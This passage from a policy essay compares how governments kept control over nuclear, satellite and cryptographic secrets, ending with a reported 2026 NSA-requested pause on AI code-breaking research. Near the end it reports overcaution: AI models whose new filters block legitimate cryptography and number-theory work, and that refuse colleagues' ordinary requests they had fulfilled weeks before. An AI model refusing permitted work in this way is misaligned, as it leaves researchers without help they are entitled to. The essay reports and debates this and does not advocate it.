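The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, moved from private to state management. Contractors had managed it since 1993, although the Ministry of Defence owned the sites. By 2020 the American company Lockheed Martin owned 51 percent of the managing consortium, and Jacobs and Serco shared the rest. Their contract was due to last until 2025.

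In November 2020 the ministry announced it would end the contract early, and it took ownership of the operating company in July 2021. It said this would simplify the relationship and give it more flexibility in managing the nuclear programme. One of the site's main projects, a new building for assembling warheads, had more than doubled in cost and was years late.

The change affected who managed the staff and who earned the profits. It had little to do with secrecy, because the ministry had always controlled access to warhead designs. AWE is a less demanding test than USEC, because its contractors never owned the sites or had other customers for warheads. But it does suggest why a government that already controls the secrets might also want ownership, since secrecy rules could not get a building finished on time.

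### The four decisions before and after

| Decision | USEC, sold in 1998 | QinetiQ, sold from 2003 to 2008 | AWE, taken back in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may see secret work | Government before and after | Government before and after | Government before and after |
| Who may do the work | Before: government. After: the company, with federal certificates and leased plants | Before: government. After: the company, within rules on conflicts of interest | Before: contractors, on the ministry's instructions. After: the ministry's own company |
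| Who may publish secret results | Government before and after | Government before and after | Government before and after |
| Who may buy the company | Before: nobody without the government's approval. After: investors, within the ownership limits | Before: buyers the ministry accepted. After: investors, subject to the special share | Before: companies the ministry accepted. After: nobody, unless the ministry sells |

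The rules on who could see and publish secret work stayed the same in all three cases. In the United States, they were based on the Atomic Energy Act and the clearance system. In Britain, the Official Secrets Act of 1989 covers government contractors as well as civil servants, so it still applied to QinetiQ's staff after they left the public sector.

Control over who could do the work and who could buy the company came mostly from sources other than classification. If the United States had declassified all its enrichment technology on the day it sold USEC, the foreign ownership limit would still have applied, the company would still have needed its certificates, and the government would still have owned the plants. If Britain had declassified everything QinetiQ knew, the ministry could still have used the special share against an unwelcome investor. Classification did add a further barrier,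 because either company could have lost access to secret work if a foreign buyer acquired it.

Some of the conditions the governments attached to the sales had end dates. The ban on large holdings in USEC lasted three years, and QinetiQ could make weapons after seven. The secrecy rules had no end dates, which supports the strong claim that state control would survive a sale of shares, but only for two of the four decisions. For the other two, a government would need to write lasting powers into the terms of sale or another law, which it could do without classifying anything.

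QinetiQ is weaker evidence than USEC on this point, because Britain kept its most sensitive research out of the sale. Neither government tried to declassify a company's secrets after selling it, so these cases cannot show that such an attempt would have failed.

### What the buyers gained

The buyers still gained real freedom. USEC abandoned AVLIS less than a year after the sale, despite the public money spent on it. In 2001 it stopped enriching uranium in Ohio, more than three years before the date in its agreement with the Treasury. The agreement allowed this if the company's credit rating fell below investment grade, which had happened in 2000. By October 2000, USEC's shares had lost over 60 percent of their value, according to GAO's *U.S. Purchase of Russian Uranium*.

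USEC also had some power over American foreign policy. It was the government's agent for buying fuel made from Russian nuclear warheads, which supplied nearly half of the enriched uranium it sold each year. It could resign on 30 days' notice, although it would have to keep buying until the end of the following year. Government Executive (2001) reported that USEC was threatening to resign, and that GAO had criticized officials for supervising the company poorly. USEC stayed in the role until the programme ended in 2013, but officials had lost some control over the company.

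QinetiQ used its freedom to expand abroad. Between 2003 and 2006 its American revenue rose more than fifteenfold, to £268.7 million, mainly because it bought companies there, while its British revenue grew by 3 percent. It sold airports in Dubai and Vancouver a radar that detects debris on runways. In three years the value of its shares rose from £125 million to £1.3 billion, including £150 million of new money, so investors made large profits despite the ministry's restrictions. The ten most senior managers had invested a total of £537,250, and their shares were worth £107 million at the flotation.

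Much of this freedom concerned prices, investment and unclassified products, but the government also could not make USEC finish AVLIS, which was secret. Classification lets officials restrict research. To get a private company to do research, they generally have to pay for it or use some other legal power. A government that sold its stake in an AI company could therefore keep the company's training methods secret, but the new owners might have no interest in building the military model the government wanted.

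Secrecy did not prevent either sale, so the sellers had little reason to declassify anything first. The reactor builders of the 1950s needed their customers to understand the technology, but USEC did not, because its customers were buying only the fuel. Most customers of an AI company likewise need only the model's answers, so a government could sell its shares in one for a good price without releasing the methods behind the model.

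## How spy satellite secrets were released after commercial imagery improved

Anyone who buys a satellite photograph can judge how sharp the camera's images are, whereas customers for enriched uranium never needed to see the machines that made it. Once companies began to sell sharp pictures of the whole Earth, the secrecy around American spy satellites protected less. The government released a good deal about those satellites between 1992 and 2026, but the dates only partly support the idea that commercial competition forced it to.

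### What was secret, and until when

In the late 1950s Congress discussed plans for photographic satellites in open hearings. The work became secret in September 1961, when the government set up the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) to build and run its spy satellites and concealed even the office's name. As Richelson (2012) recounts in *Lifting the Veil on NRO Satellite Systems and Ground Stations*, President Jimmy Carter acknowledged in October 1978 that the United States took photographs from orbit, but officials then released nothing about the satellites themselves.

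In the early 1970s, the NRO's director suggested acknowledging the office. According to the National Security Archive, Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, feared a "slippery slope" from harmless disclosures to damaging ones. The Pentagon announced the office's existence on 18 September 1992, nine months after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992) gave the NRO's name, mission and place in the department but did not describe any satellite.

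The first pictures came out in 1995. That February, President Clinton signed the White House's *Executive Order 12951* (1995), which gave officials 18 months to declassify the images from three early programmes, Corona, Argon and Lanyard, and hand them to the National Archives. The order covered more than 800,000 images, according to the NRO's *President Orders Declassification of Historic Satellite Imagery* (1995). It covered only the pictures, so the NRO had to get separate permission in April to explain how the satellites worked.

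The US government took two attempts to declassify Gambit, whose satellites photographed selected targets in close-up, and Hexagon, whose satellites covered wide areas. In 1997 the NRO's director, Keith Hall, proposed releasing the pictures and most of the technical details of both within the year. But the September 2002 release included only the images from Gambit's first camera, the KH-7, except those of Israel, and the images from a separate mapping camera on Hexagon. The NRO released the programmes' histories in September 2011. It blacked out most of the pictures in them at first, because another agency controlled the imagery, and posted fuller versions that December.

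The newest release concerns the Jumpseat satellites, which intercepted signals instead of taking pictures. A memorandum dated 4 December 2025 declassified their existence, according to The Aviationist's *NRO Officially Declassifies JUMPSEAT First Gen Signals Intelligence Satellites* (2026), and the NRO announced it on 28 January 2026 in *Declassifying JUMPSEAT* (2026).

The table shows the number of years between the end of each programme and its main release. Resolution is roughly the size of the smallest detail a picture shows.

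| Programme | What it collected | Ended | Released | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corona | Wide-area pictures, 1.8 m at best | 1972 | 1995 | 23 |
| Argon | Mapping pictures, 140 m | 1964 | 1995 | 31 |
| Lanyard | Close-up pictures, 1.2 m at best | 1963 | 1995 | 32 |
| Gambit, KH-7 camera | Close-up pictures, 0.6 m at best | 1967 | 2002 | 35 |
| Hexagon, mapping camera | Mapping pictures, much coarser than the main cameras' | 1980 | 2002 | 22 |
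| Gambit, KH-8 camera | Close-up pictures, sharper than the KH-7's | 1984 | 2011 | 27 |
| Hexagon, main cameras | Wide-area pictures, 0.3 to 0.6 m | 1984 | 2011 | 27 |
| Grab | Radar signals | 1962 | 1998 | 36 |
| Poppy | Radar signals | 1977 | 2005 | 28 |
| Quill | Radar pictures, on a single flight | 1964 | 2012 | 48 |
| Jumpseat | Signals | 2006 | 2025 | 19 |

Most of the dates come from Richelson. He gives Quill's delay before release as 38 years, but his own dates are 48 years apart. Hexagon's delay falls to 25 years if the programme ended with a failed launch in 1986.

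### What the public could buy

The US government's civil Landsat programme launched its first satellite in July 1972, two months after the last Corona launch. The Landsat satellite's pictures were more than forty times coarser than Corona's best. France, Russia and then American companies gradually narrowed the gap.

| Year | Source of the pictures | Resolution | What an observer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
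| 1972 | Landsat 1, United States | 80 m | Large fields, forests, the outline of a city |
| 1982 | Landsat 4, United States | 30 m | Airfields, large industrial sites |
| 1986 | SPOT 1, France | 10 m | Runways, big buildings, large ships |
| 1992 | Former Soviet spy cameras, Russia | 2 m | Houses, large aircraft |
| 1999 | Ikonos, from the American company Space Imaging | 1 m | Cars as small blobs; bombers distinct from fighters |
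| 2001 | QuickBird, from the American company DigitalGlobe | 0.6 m | Cars distinct from lorries |
| 2014 | WorldView-3, also from DigitalGlobe | 0.3 m | Types of vehicle, larger road markings |

A family car covers about 8 square metres. In a SPOT picture it fills less than a tenth of one pixel, so it can't be seen. It covers about 8 pixels in an Ikonos picture and about 90 in one from WorldView-3. Film has no pixels, and analysts measure its sharpness differently, so a film camera rated at one metre usually shows more detail than a digital camera with one-metre pixels. Comparisons between the two tables are therefore rough, and they tend to make the commercial satellites look better than they were.

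Private companies needed a government licence to sell these pictures. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 made licences practical to obtain, and in March 1994 Clinton signed a directive that favoured licensing satellites that matched what foreign rivals sold or planned to sell. A month later the Commerce Department licensed the project that became Ikonos. In June 2014, after DigitalGlobe complained about foreign competition, the department relaxed the resolution limit on images American companies could sell, from 0.5 m to 0.25 m.

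Foreign competition clearly moved these licensing decisions. Whether it also moved the declassification of spy satellites is harder to establish.

### Whether competition forced the releases

The release of images from the Corona spy satellites doesn't fit well with the theory that better commercial imagery led to declassification. When Clinton released them in February 1995, French commercial satellite pictures had a resolution of 10 metres, and Ikonos was more than four years from orbit. Only Russian pictures came close to the sharpness of Corona's best. The prospect of competition may still have influenced the decision, because the government had already agreed to let an American company sell one-metre pictures, and 1960s photographs of similar sharpness could hardly reveal much after that. However, officials gave a different reason for the release.

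Officials said that environmental scientists needed the images, and they did. Corona began photographing the Earth twelve years before Landsat, so its film could show how far a glacier reached, or where a forest stood, in the 1960s. According to Hernandez, a task force began studying the environmental uses of spy satellite pictures in the spring of 1992. But this need does not explain why the NRO also released the satellites' designs, or why it later declassified signals satellites, which were of no use to glaciologists.

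The end of the Cold War probably mattered more than better commercial imagery. In 1972, officials seriously considered releasing Corona to show that the United States could check Soviet compliance with a new arms treaty. They prepared a film about the programme for the public, then kept it secret for 23 years. The images were as useful to science in 1995 as they had been in 1972, but the Soviet Union, their main target, no longer existed.

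The best evidence that commercial competition influenced the releases comes from 2002, when officials released Hexagon mapping pictures from as late as 1980 but withheld KH-8 pictures from 1966. Age therefore cannot have been the test. Richelson attributes the difference mainly to sharpness, because the KH-8 and Hexagon's main cameras had produced better pictures than even the new commercial satellites could. Some officials also objected to releasing any images of Israel. On this account, commercial imagery limited how sharp a picture officials were willing to release, but only loosely. By August 2000, when Ikonos was selling one-metre pictures, they had approved the release of KH-7 pictures with details down to 0.6 m.

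Little happened for years afterwards, although commercial pictures kept improving. Clinton's 1995 order had also told agencies to review images from later satellites, but they effectively ignored it until the director of national intelligence ordered them to restart the reviews in May 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Imagery Set to be Disclosed in 2013* (2012). The NRO timed the 2011 release for its fiftieth-anniversary gala, much as it had released Grab in 1998 for the 75th anniversary of the laboratory that built it. Better commercial pictures made the 2011 release less risky, but they had been available for some time before anyone acted.

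No company sold anything like the product of signals satellites when officials released Grab and Poppy. If commercial competition had been the main cause of declassification, signals programmes should have stayed secret longer than photographic ones. But officials released Grab, Poppy and Jumpseat after an average of 28 years, the same as for the seven photographic entries in the table. Three cases are too few to prove much, and the Grab and Poppy releases contained far less detail than Corona's. Still, age and changed political circumstances were apparently enough to get the basic facts released without a commercial rival.

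Outsiders with no commercial satellites forced some other disclosures more directly. The NRO began acknowledging its launches in December 1996 because amateur observers could already identify them from the launch site and the orbit, and its managers thought that denying the obvious weakened respect for real secrets. The existence of the Quill satellite became public after one person filed a records request in 2009 and the NRO learned that it could not legally keep it classified.

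### Old pictures and current satellites

None of these releases revealed what American spy satellites could do at the time. Hernandez reported that officials in 1995 had no plan to release newer images automatically after a set number of years. When the NRO opened the Gambit and Hexagon files in 2011, it withheld anything that would reveal facts about later satellites. In 1976 the United States began replacing its film satellites with ones that had electronic cameras, and officials have released very little about these newer satellites or their successors.

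The US government is careful about releasing images from current spy satellites, and one exception shows why. In August 2019 President Trump posted a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch site on Twitter. Amateur observers worked out which satellite had taken it, and analysts estimated that it showed details of about 10 centimetres, several times finer than any image on sale. Foreign governments could learn more about current American cameras from this photograph than from the whole Corona archive. The government formally declassified it three years later.

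The public got up-to-date satellite pictures because the government allowed companies to build their own satellites. Declassification released only pictures from the 1960s and 1970s. The KH-7 spy satellite could resolve details of 0.6 m by 1966, but customers couldn't buy comparable pictures until 2001. That gap is far longer than the one between closed and open AI models.

### Licences and the power to stop imaging

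American satellite companies need a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Under a provision of the licence called shutter control, the government can order a company to withhold imagery for national security. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) explains that such an order is largely protected from constitutional objections to censorship because it would go to a satellite company and not to a news publisher.

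By May 2026 the government had never formally used this power, having found easier ways to restrict images. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available imaging time over the country on the only commercial satellite whose images were sharp enough to be useful. News organizations could not get the pictures and, as the satellite-tracking site KeepTrack points out, had no order to challenge in court.

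Congress passed a law in 1996 that bars American companies from selling satellite pictures of Israel that are more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. Officials set the limit at 2 m and left it there until 2020, when they lowered it to 0.4 m. French satellite pictures sharper than a metre had been on sale since 2012, so the 2 m limit stayed in place for about eight years after the law's test no longer justified it.

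New licensing rules in 2020 applied the same idea to every satellite. The Commerce Department now asks whether customers could get substantially the same pictures elsewhere:

- If foreign suppliers sell them, the company faces only the minimum conditions in the law.
- If only American companies sell them, the government can also order temporary limits on imaging.
- If nobody else sells them, it can add special conditions, but for no more than three years.

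Any restriction must apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". Under these rules, the government's formal power to restrict imagery shrinks as foreign satellites catch up. A similar rule for AI would loosen controls on an American company whenever a foreign rival released an equally good model.

### The blackout of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first days of the war, reporters used commercial satellite pictures to show damage to American bases before the Pentagon described it. They also used them to show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on a school that killed 175 people. Many of the pictures came from Planet Labs, a California company that photographs most of the Earth's land every day.

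On 6 March Planet began delaying the release of new pictures of the Gulf by four days. Five days later it extended the delay to two weeks and added Iran. On 4 April it stopped releasing them indefinitely, telling customers that the government had asked all imagery providers to do so "voluntarily". Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* that Vantor, a competitor, said nobody in the government had contacted it. Vantor restricted pictures of the region anyway, under its own policy.

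A request was probably safer for officials than an order. The 2020 rules would have made it hard to justify an order against pictures that foreign satellites could also take, and an order might have led to a lawsuit. Companies that depend on the government as a customer also have good reason to agree to its requests. The NRO plans to spend more than $4 billion on commercial imagery over ten years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO Declassifies Cold War Era Intel Satellite*. In 2025 the Trump administration reportedly proposed cutting that spending, and Congress moved to restore it.

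The US government had used its position as a buyer more openly in 2025, when it temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that the US had paid for. It needed no power over the satellite companies to do this.

Some delay was arguably justified in 2026, because fresh pictures of a base show where aircraft and troops are, and Iran might have obtained them through an intermediary. Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any American company, and Iran had other sources. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, said that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem and that the indefinite delay was probably a response to embarrassing disclosures. His point about timing is persuasive, because troops and aircraft move, so older pictures are less useful for targeting them but can still show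 a destroyed school. His guess about motives is harder to check, since the Pentagon and the NRO would not discuss the request.

The blackout did not hide the damage for long. In May the *Washington Post* counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the *Post*'s reporters started with 128 pictures published by Iranian media and checked 109 of them against images from Sentinel-2, a European public satellite programme. Sentinel-2's 10 m resolution is enough to confirm that a large building has gone but not to identify a damaged radar. The *Post* also used older Planet pictures, and one of its reporters said newer ones would have made the count more precise.

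Foreign sellers gained business too. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the government's Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese companies and others quickly offered pictures of the places American firms had stopped showing. By July, European authorities had delayed imagery of the Gulf of Oman after an American diplomatic request. The US government also imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying imagery to Iran, but it could not switch off their satellites. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites, and the newest three became fully operational in June. They have a resolution of 0.25 m. The country built them with a Finnish company, however, and still depends partly on Finland's export rules.

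SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in early July that Planet had lifted its restrictions after nearly four months. But in late November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) described access as only partly restored. By then the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

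## How the US government lost control of cryptography, and its 2026 attempt to limit AI code-breaking research

American cryptographers can publish new codes without permission, whereas American satellite companies still need a licence to photograph the Earth. For about 25 years after President Harry Truman created the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1952, nearly every American who knew much about making and breaking codes worked for the agency or its contractors. Between 1976 and 2000 the government lost that near-monopoly, and then most of its legal power over outsiders working on codes.

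By late 2026, AI models had become good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in codes that protect the internet. According to press reports, the NSA asked the companies that built the models to stop looking for these weaknesses.

### Codes outside the government

With older codes, the sender and receiver must first share a secret key. In public-key cryptography, each person has two keys. They publish one, which anyone can use to lock a message to them, and keep the other private. Only the private key can unlock the message.

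Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography in November 1976. Within a year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT had found a practical version, which they named RSA after their initials. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977 and offered readers the full paper by post.

American arms export rules covered codes and technical information as well as weapons, so a talk to a foreign audience could in principle count as an export. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, sent a letter to the engineering society that published much of this research, warning that its conferences might break the rules. He did not mention his employer. MIT stopped mailing out the RSA paper until its lawyers were satisfied. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' work himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought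 a professor would be safer than a student if the government prosecuted.

No prosecution followed. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that it would be unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private researchers from disclosing their own ideas about cryptography.

### George Davida and voluntary review

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had meanwhile applied for a patent on a device for encrypting data. In April 1978 he received an order under the Invention Secrecy Act to keep the device secret. His university protested publicly, newspapers took up the case, and officials withdrew the order in June. A group of inventors in Seattle had received a similar order for a device that scrambled telephone calls, and officials did not withdraw that one until October.

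The NSA also tried to take over some research funding. In 1980 Adleman learned that the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, would not pay for part of his cryptography work because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. He objected because he feared the NSA would then control what he could publish.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted the agency to see cryptography papers before they were published. A panel convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, considered a compulsory system and in 1981 recommended a voluntary one. Researchers could send their papers to the NSA and were free to refuse any changes it requested. Davida, a member of the panel, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm research.

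The voluntary scheme worked only if everyone who had a copy of a paper cooperated. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, on fast encryption software. Xerox agreed, but one of the paper's outside reviewers gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

IBM kept a powerful code-breaking method secret for much longer, around sixteen years, though no law forced it to. Its researchers learned of the method in 1974 and kept it to themselves at the NSA's request. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it in about 1990, and IBM confirmed only in 1994 that it had already known. However, few people outside government were working on code-breaking in 1974, and those who were had no AI models to help them.

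### The earlier British discovery

Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, had discovered public-key cryptography before the Americans. They could not publish it, and GCHQ did not acknowledge the work until December 1997.

| Discovery | GCHQ, in secret | Published elsewhere | Years from publication to GCHQ's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages without a shared secret key | James Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 21 |
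| The method now known as RSA | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 20 |
| A way for two strangers to agree on a key | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 21 |

Britain kept Cocks's discovery secret for 24 years and announced it a few weeks after Ellis died. For the last 20 of those years, anyone could read the same mathematics in a library, so the secrecy hid little more than the fact that Britain had made the discovery first.

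The delay did the public very little harm, because outsiders had the knowledge anyway, but it deprived the three men of credit for most of their careers. It also shows that a public rediscovery does little to get the original secret released. GCHQ officials had no need to act when the American papers appeared, and outsiders could not ask for documents they did not suspect existed.

### Bernstein and the end of the export controls

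By the early 1990s the American government could no longer keep cryptography out of universities, but it could still restrict exports of encryption software. Companies could generally export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the 128-bit keys in the stronger American products had about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possibilities. In 1995 a French student showed how weak the export versions were by decrypting a message protected by one of them in about eight days on borrowed computers.

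The Clinton administration tried to allow strong encryption while keeping access for the police and intelligence agencies. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper Chip, a device that would encrypt communications while government agencies held copies of the keys (Castro, 2026, *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*). Technology companies and security researchers opposed the chip. The computer scientist Matt Blaze then found a serious flaw in its design, and the administration eventually abandoned it.

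Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 to challenge the export rules after the State Department told him that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal district judge ruled in 1996 that computer source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The full appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. A judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003.

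*Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. Like the *Progressive* case over the hydrogen bomb article, it ended without a final ruling from a higher court. In April 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

The government loosened the rules in stages:

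- At the end of 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's list of weapons to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys.
- In 1998 it dropped that promise as a condition for 56-bit products.
- In January 2000 it allowed companies to export consumer products of any strength to most countries after a single review. Anyone could post encryption source code online if they notified the government.

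The lawsuits put pressure on officials, but commerce probably mattered more. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and American companies complained that the rules sent customers to foreign competitors. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The limits on American exports could not keep strong encryption from a foreign government that wanted it.

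The NSA still classifies many of its own codes and most of what it knows about breaking other people's, and exporters still have to follow some reporting rules. But the government lost the power to decide whether private researchers could publish and companies could sell strong encryption to ordinary customers. That counts against the strong claim that classification makes government control permanent, although the government had never controlled private cryptography through a born-secret law like the Atomic Energy Act.

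### From private talks to a pause

Most of what is known about the 2026 restrictions comes from anonymous sources. VandeHei wrote that private talks between the Trump administration and the leading AI companies began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were progressing much faster than expected in the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

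Two sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a 6 December report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to one of them, and Google's had practically stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The dates are also uncertain, because *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) placed the order to stop at the end of November, which is hard to reconcile with a pause that began in October unless the agency asked more than once.

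*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the week the public warnings began. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum codes, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA urged organizations to move to post-quantum codes immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight large technology companies backed the call. The government said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

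On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to confine any further research to a small team that worked closely with the NSA, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the post-quantum codes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has approved. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.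 They did not mention a pause but warned, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

The Reuters report the next day described three proposals that the NSA had shared with the companies. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in codes. The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery.

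Two days later the NSA told Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was helping the companies defend their models, research and staff against foreign spies. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The agency could have issued this denial even if it had asked for a pause, if it regarded the pause as protection.

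Anthropic announced wider restrictions at about the same time in *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, the details of which Grubbs (2026) quotes in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*. Customers may no longer use Claude to develop new ways to break widely used codes or to solve the mathematical problems on which those codes depend. The company acknowledged that its filters might also block legitimate work, such as the design of new codes and some research in number theory. It expected them to affect fewer than six in every 100,000 sessions on its Opus models. The people affected would be a small share of Claude's customers but could include a large share of the world's cryptographers, because there are so few of them.

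### What is unknown about the NSA's proposals

Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant its proposals to become formal rules, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) called the agency's action a directive, which suggests the companies had no choice, but also found its legal authority unclear.

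No existing law fits the clearance proposal well. The companies found these weaknesses with their own models and money, so the ordinary classification system would cover the research only if they accepted contracts that gave the government control of the results. A small team that worked with the NSA might accept such a contract without much argument. Customers and university researchers would be harder to include, since most have no contract with the agency.

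The government could also use export controls, as it did in June 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department has traditionally regulated cryptography exports. Its rules could limit what a company shares with foreign customers or its own foreign staff, but they would not obviously require an American mathematician to get a clearance.

So far a request seems to have been enough. The companies also have reason to keep the NSA's goodwill because the agency helps test their new models before release. It had taken a key role in the voluntary testing programme by August, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the arrangement to a "secret regulatory regime", but he thought the handling of the encryption problem was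 sensible.

### Whether the government should decide

In a podcast released on 6 December, OpenAI's Sam Altman called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies do such work and who sees the results. Geo News carried the Reuters report that included his remarks.

Altman's position has considerable merit. A weakness in a widely used encryption method could expose banks, hospitals and armies at once, and a company has no special right to decide when the world should learn of it. American intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the research. Stopping the work would leave less for spies to steal, whereas better security would protect only what a company had already found. The NSA might also be able to judge which foreign governments were close to the same discovery, which the companies could not do even if they all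 behaved well.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security researcher, thinks the attempt will fail because foreign companies will do whatever research Americans cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", he told Reuters. He also doubts that the NSA is a suitable guardian, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. An agency that sees every new weakness first could keep some for its own use. Castro, who works at a technology policy think tank, points to an earlier breach of trust. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA had secretly worked to weaken encryption, including by influencing a federal standard for generating keys, which the standards institute later withdrew.

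The history of cryptography supports Soghoian's argument about publication, but its implications for code-breaking are less clear. Diffie and Hellman needed little more than time and ideas, whereas in 2026 the fastest progress comes from frontier models owned by a few companies. Officials can therefore slow much of the research by talking to three of those companies. Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that the NSA could now achieve what it failed to do in the 1970s. He reports that the models have begun refusing ordinary requests from his colleagues that they fulfilled only weeks earlier. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that small ones won't get.

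How long the American lead lasts matters more than whether it is permanent. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese AI models were 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also applied to code-breaking, a Chinese company could match the October 2026 abilities of Anthropic's models by about January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum codes in the first half of 2027, and many other organizations will take longer. In that case, the pause would protect only the early part of the move. But code-breaking may also need specialists and enormous computing power, which could make the real gap longer than 90 days.

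The pause also has a downside for defenders. Cryptographers trust a code only after many people have tried and failed to break it, and the world is about to depend on relatively new ones. If American companies stop testing these post-quantum codes during the switch to them, a foreign government might be the first to find a flaw.

### What would end the pause, and who would decide

Neither the NSA nor the companies have published a date or a condition for resuming the research. The most natural time to resume would be after the world has replaced the vulnerable codes. Even then, a weakness in the old codes could remain dangerous for as long as old messages mattered, because foreign governments may have recorded them to read later. Anthropic's new restrictions also cover attacks on the post-quantum replacements, so completing the switch to them would not by itself end the restrictions.

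A foreign publication could end the pause sooner. If a Chinese or European team published the same weaknesses, American companies would gain little by staying silent. The British case suggests that officials might still keep the original findings secret for years, but the companies would have a much stronger argument for resuming work.

Formal rules might turn the pause into a more lasting restriction. If the NSA adopted its proposals, research could restart inside the companies, but only for people with clearances, and the agency would see the results first. The clearance requirement would exclude many of the companies' foreign staff. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers feared that officials would classify the cryptographers' own work and forbid them to see it. According to Grubbs, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further on 8 December and suggested that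 the government might reserve certain dangerous abilities, including code-breaking, for its own institutions and national laboratories.

Courts could strike down compulsory rules, but they would have little to rule on if companies paused voluntarily. Davida had a secrecy order to show the newspapers, and Bernstein had a letter telling him to get a licence. A company that has agreed to stop has no reason to sue, and a professor whose request Claude refuses would be objecting to Anthropic's terms of use, which the First Amendment does not govern. To win a First Amendment case, the professor would probably have to prove that the government had forced Anthropic to write those terms.

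Each company is formally free to restart the research whenever it likes, but it would have to defy the agency that helps test its models, and the government has already shown that it can restrict the sale of those models. The decision therefore rests largely with the NSA and the White House, where Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a task force on superintelligent AI. On 5 December, Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential" but did not say when the research could resume.

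## Declassification in Britain, France, Russia, Israel and China

Governments outside the United States also release secrets slowly. GCHQ took two decades to acknowledge public-key cryptography after Americans had published it. Britain, France, Russia, Israel and China all set a date by which old government records should normally open, but all five make exceptions that cover weapons. Officials in each country have also closed records that historians were already reading or expected to see.

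### Britain

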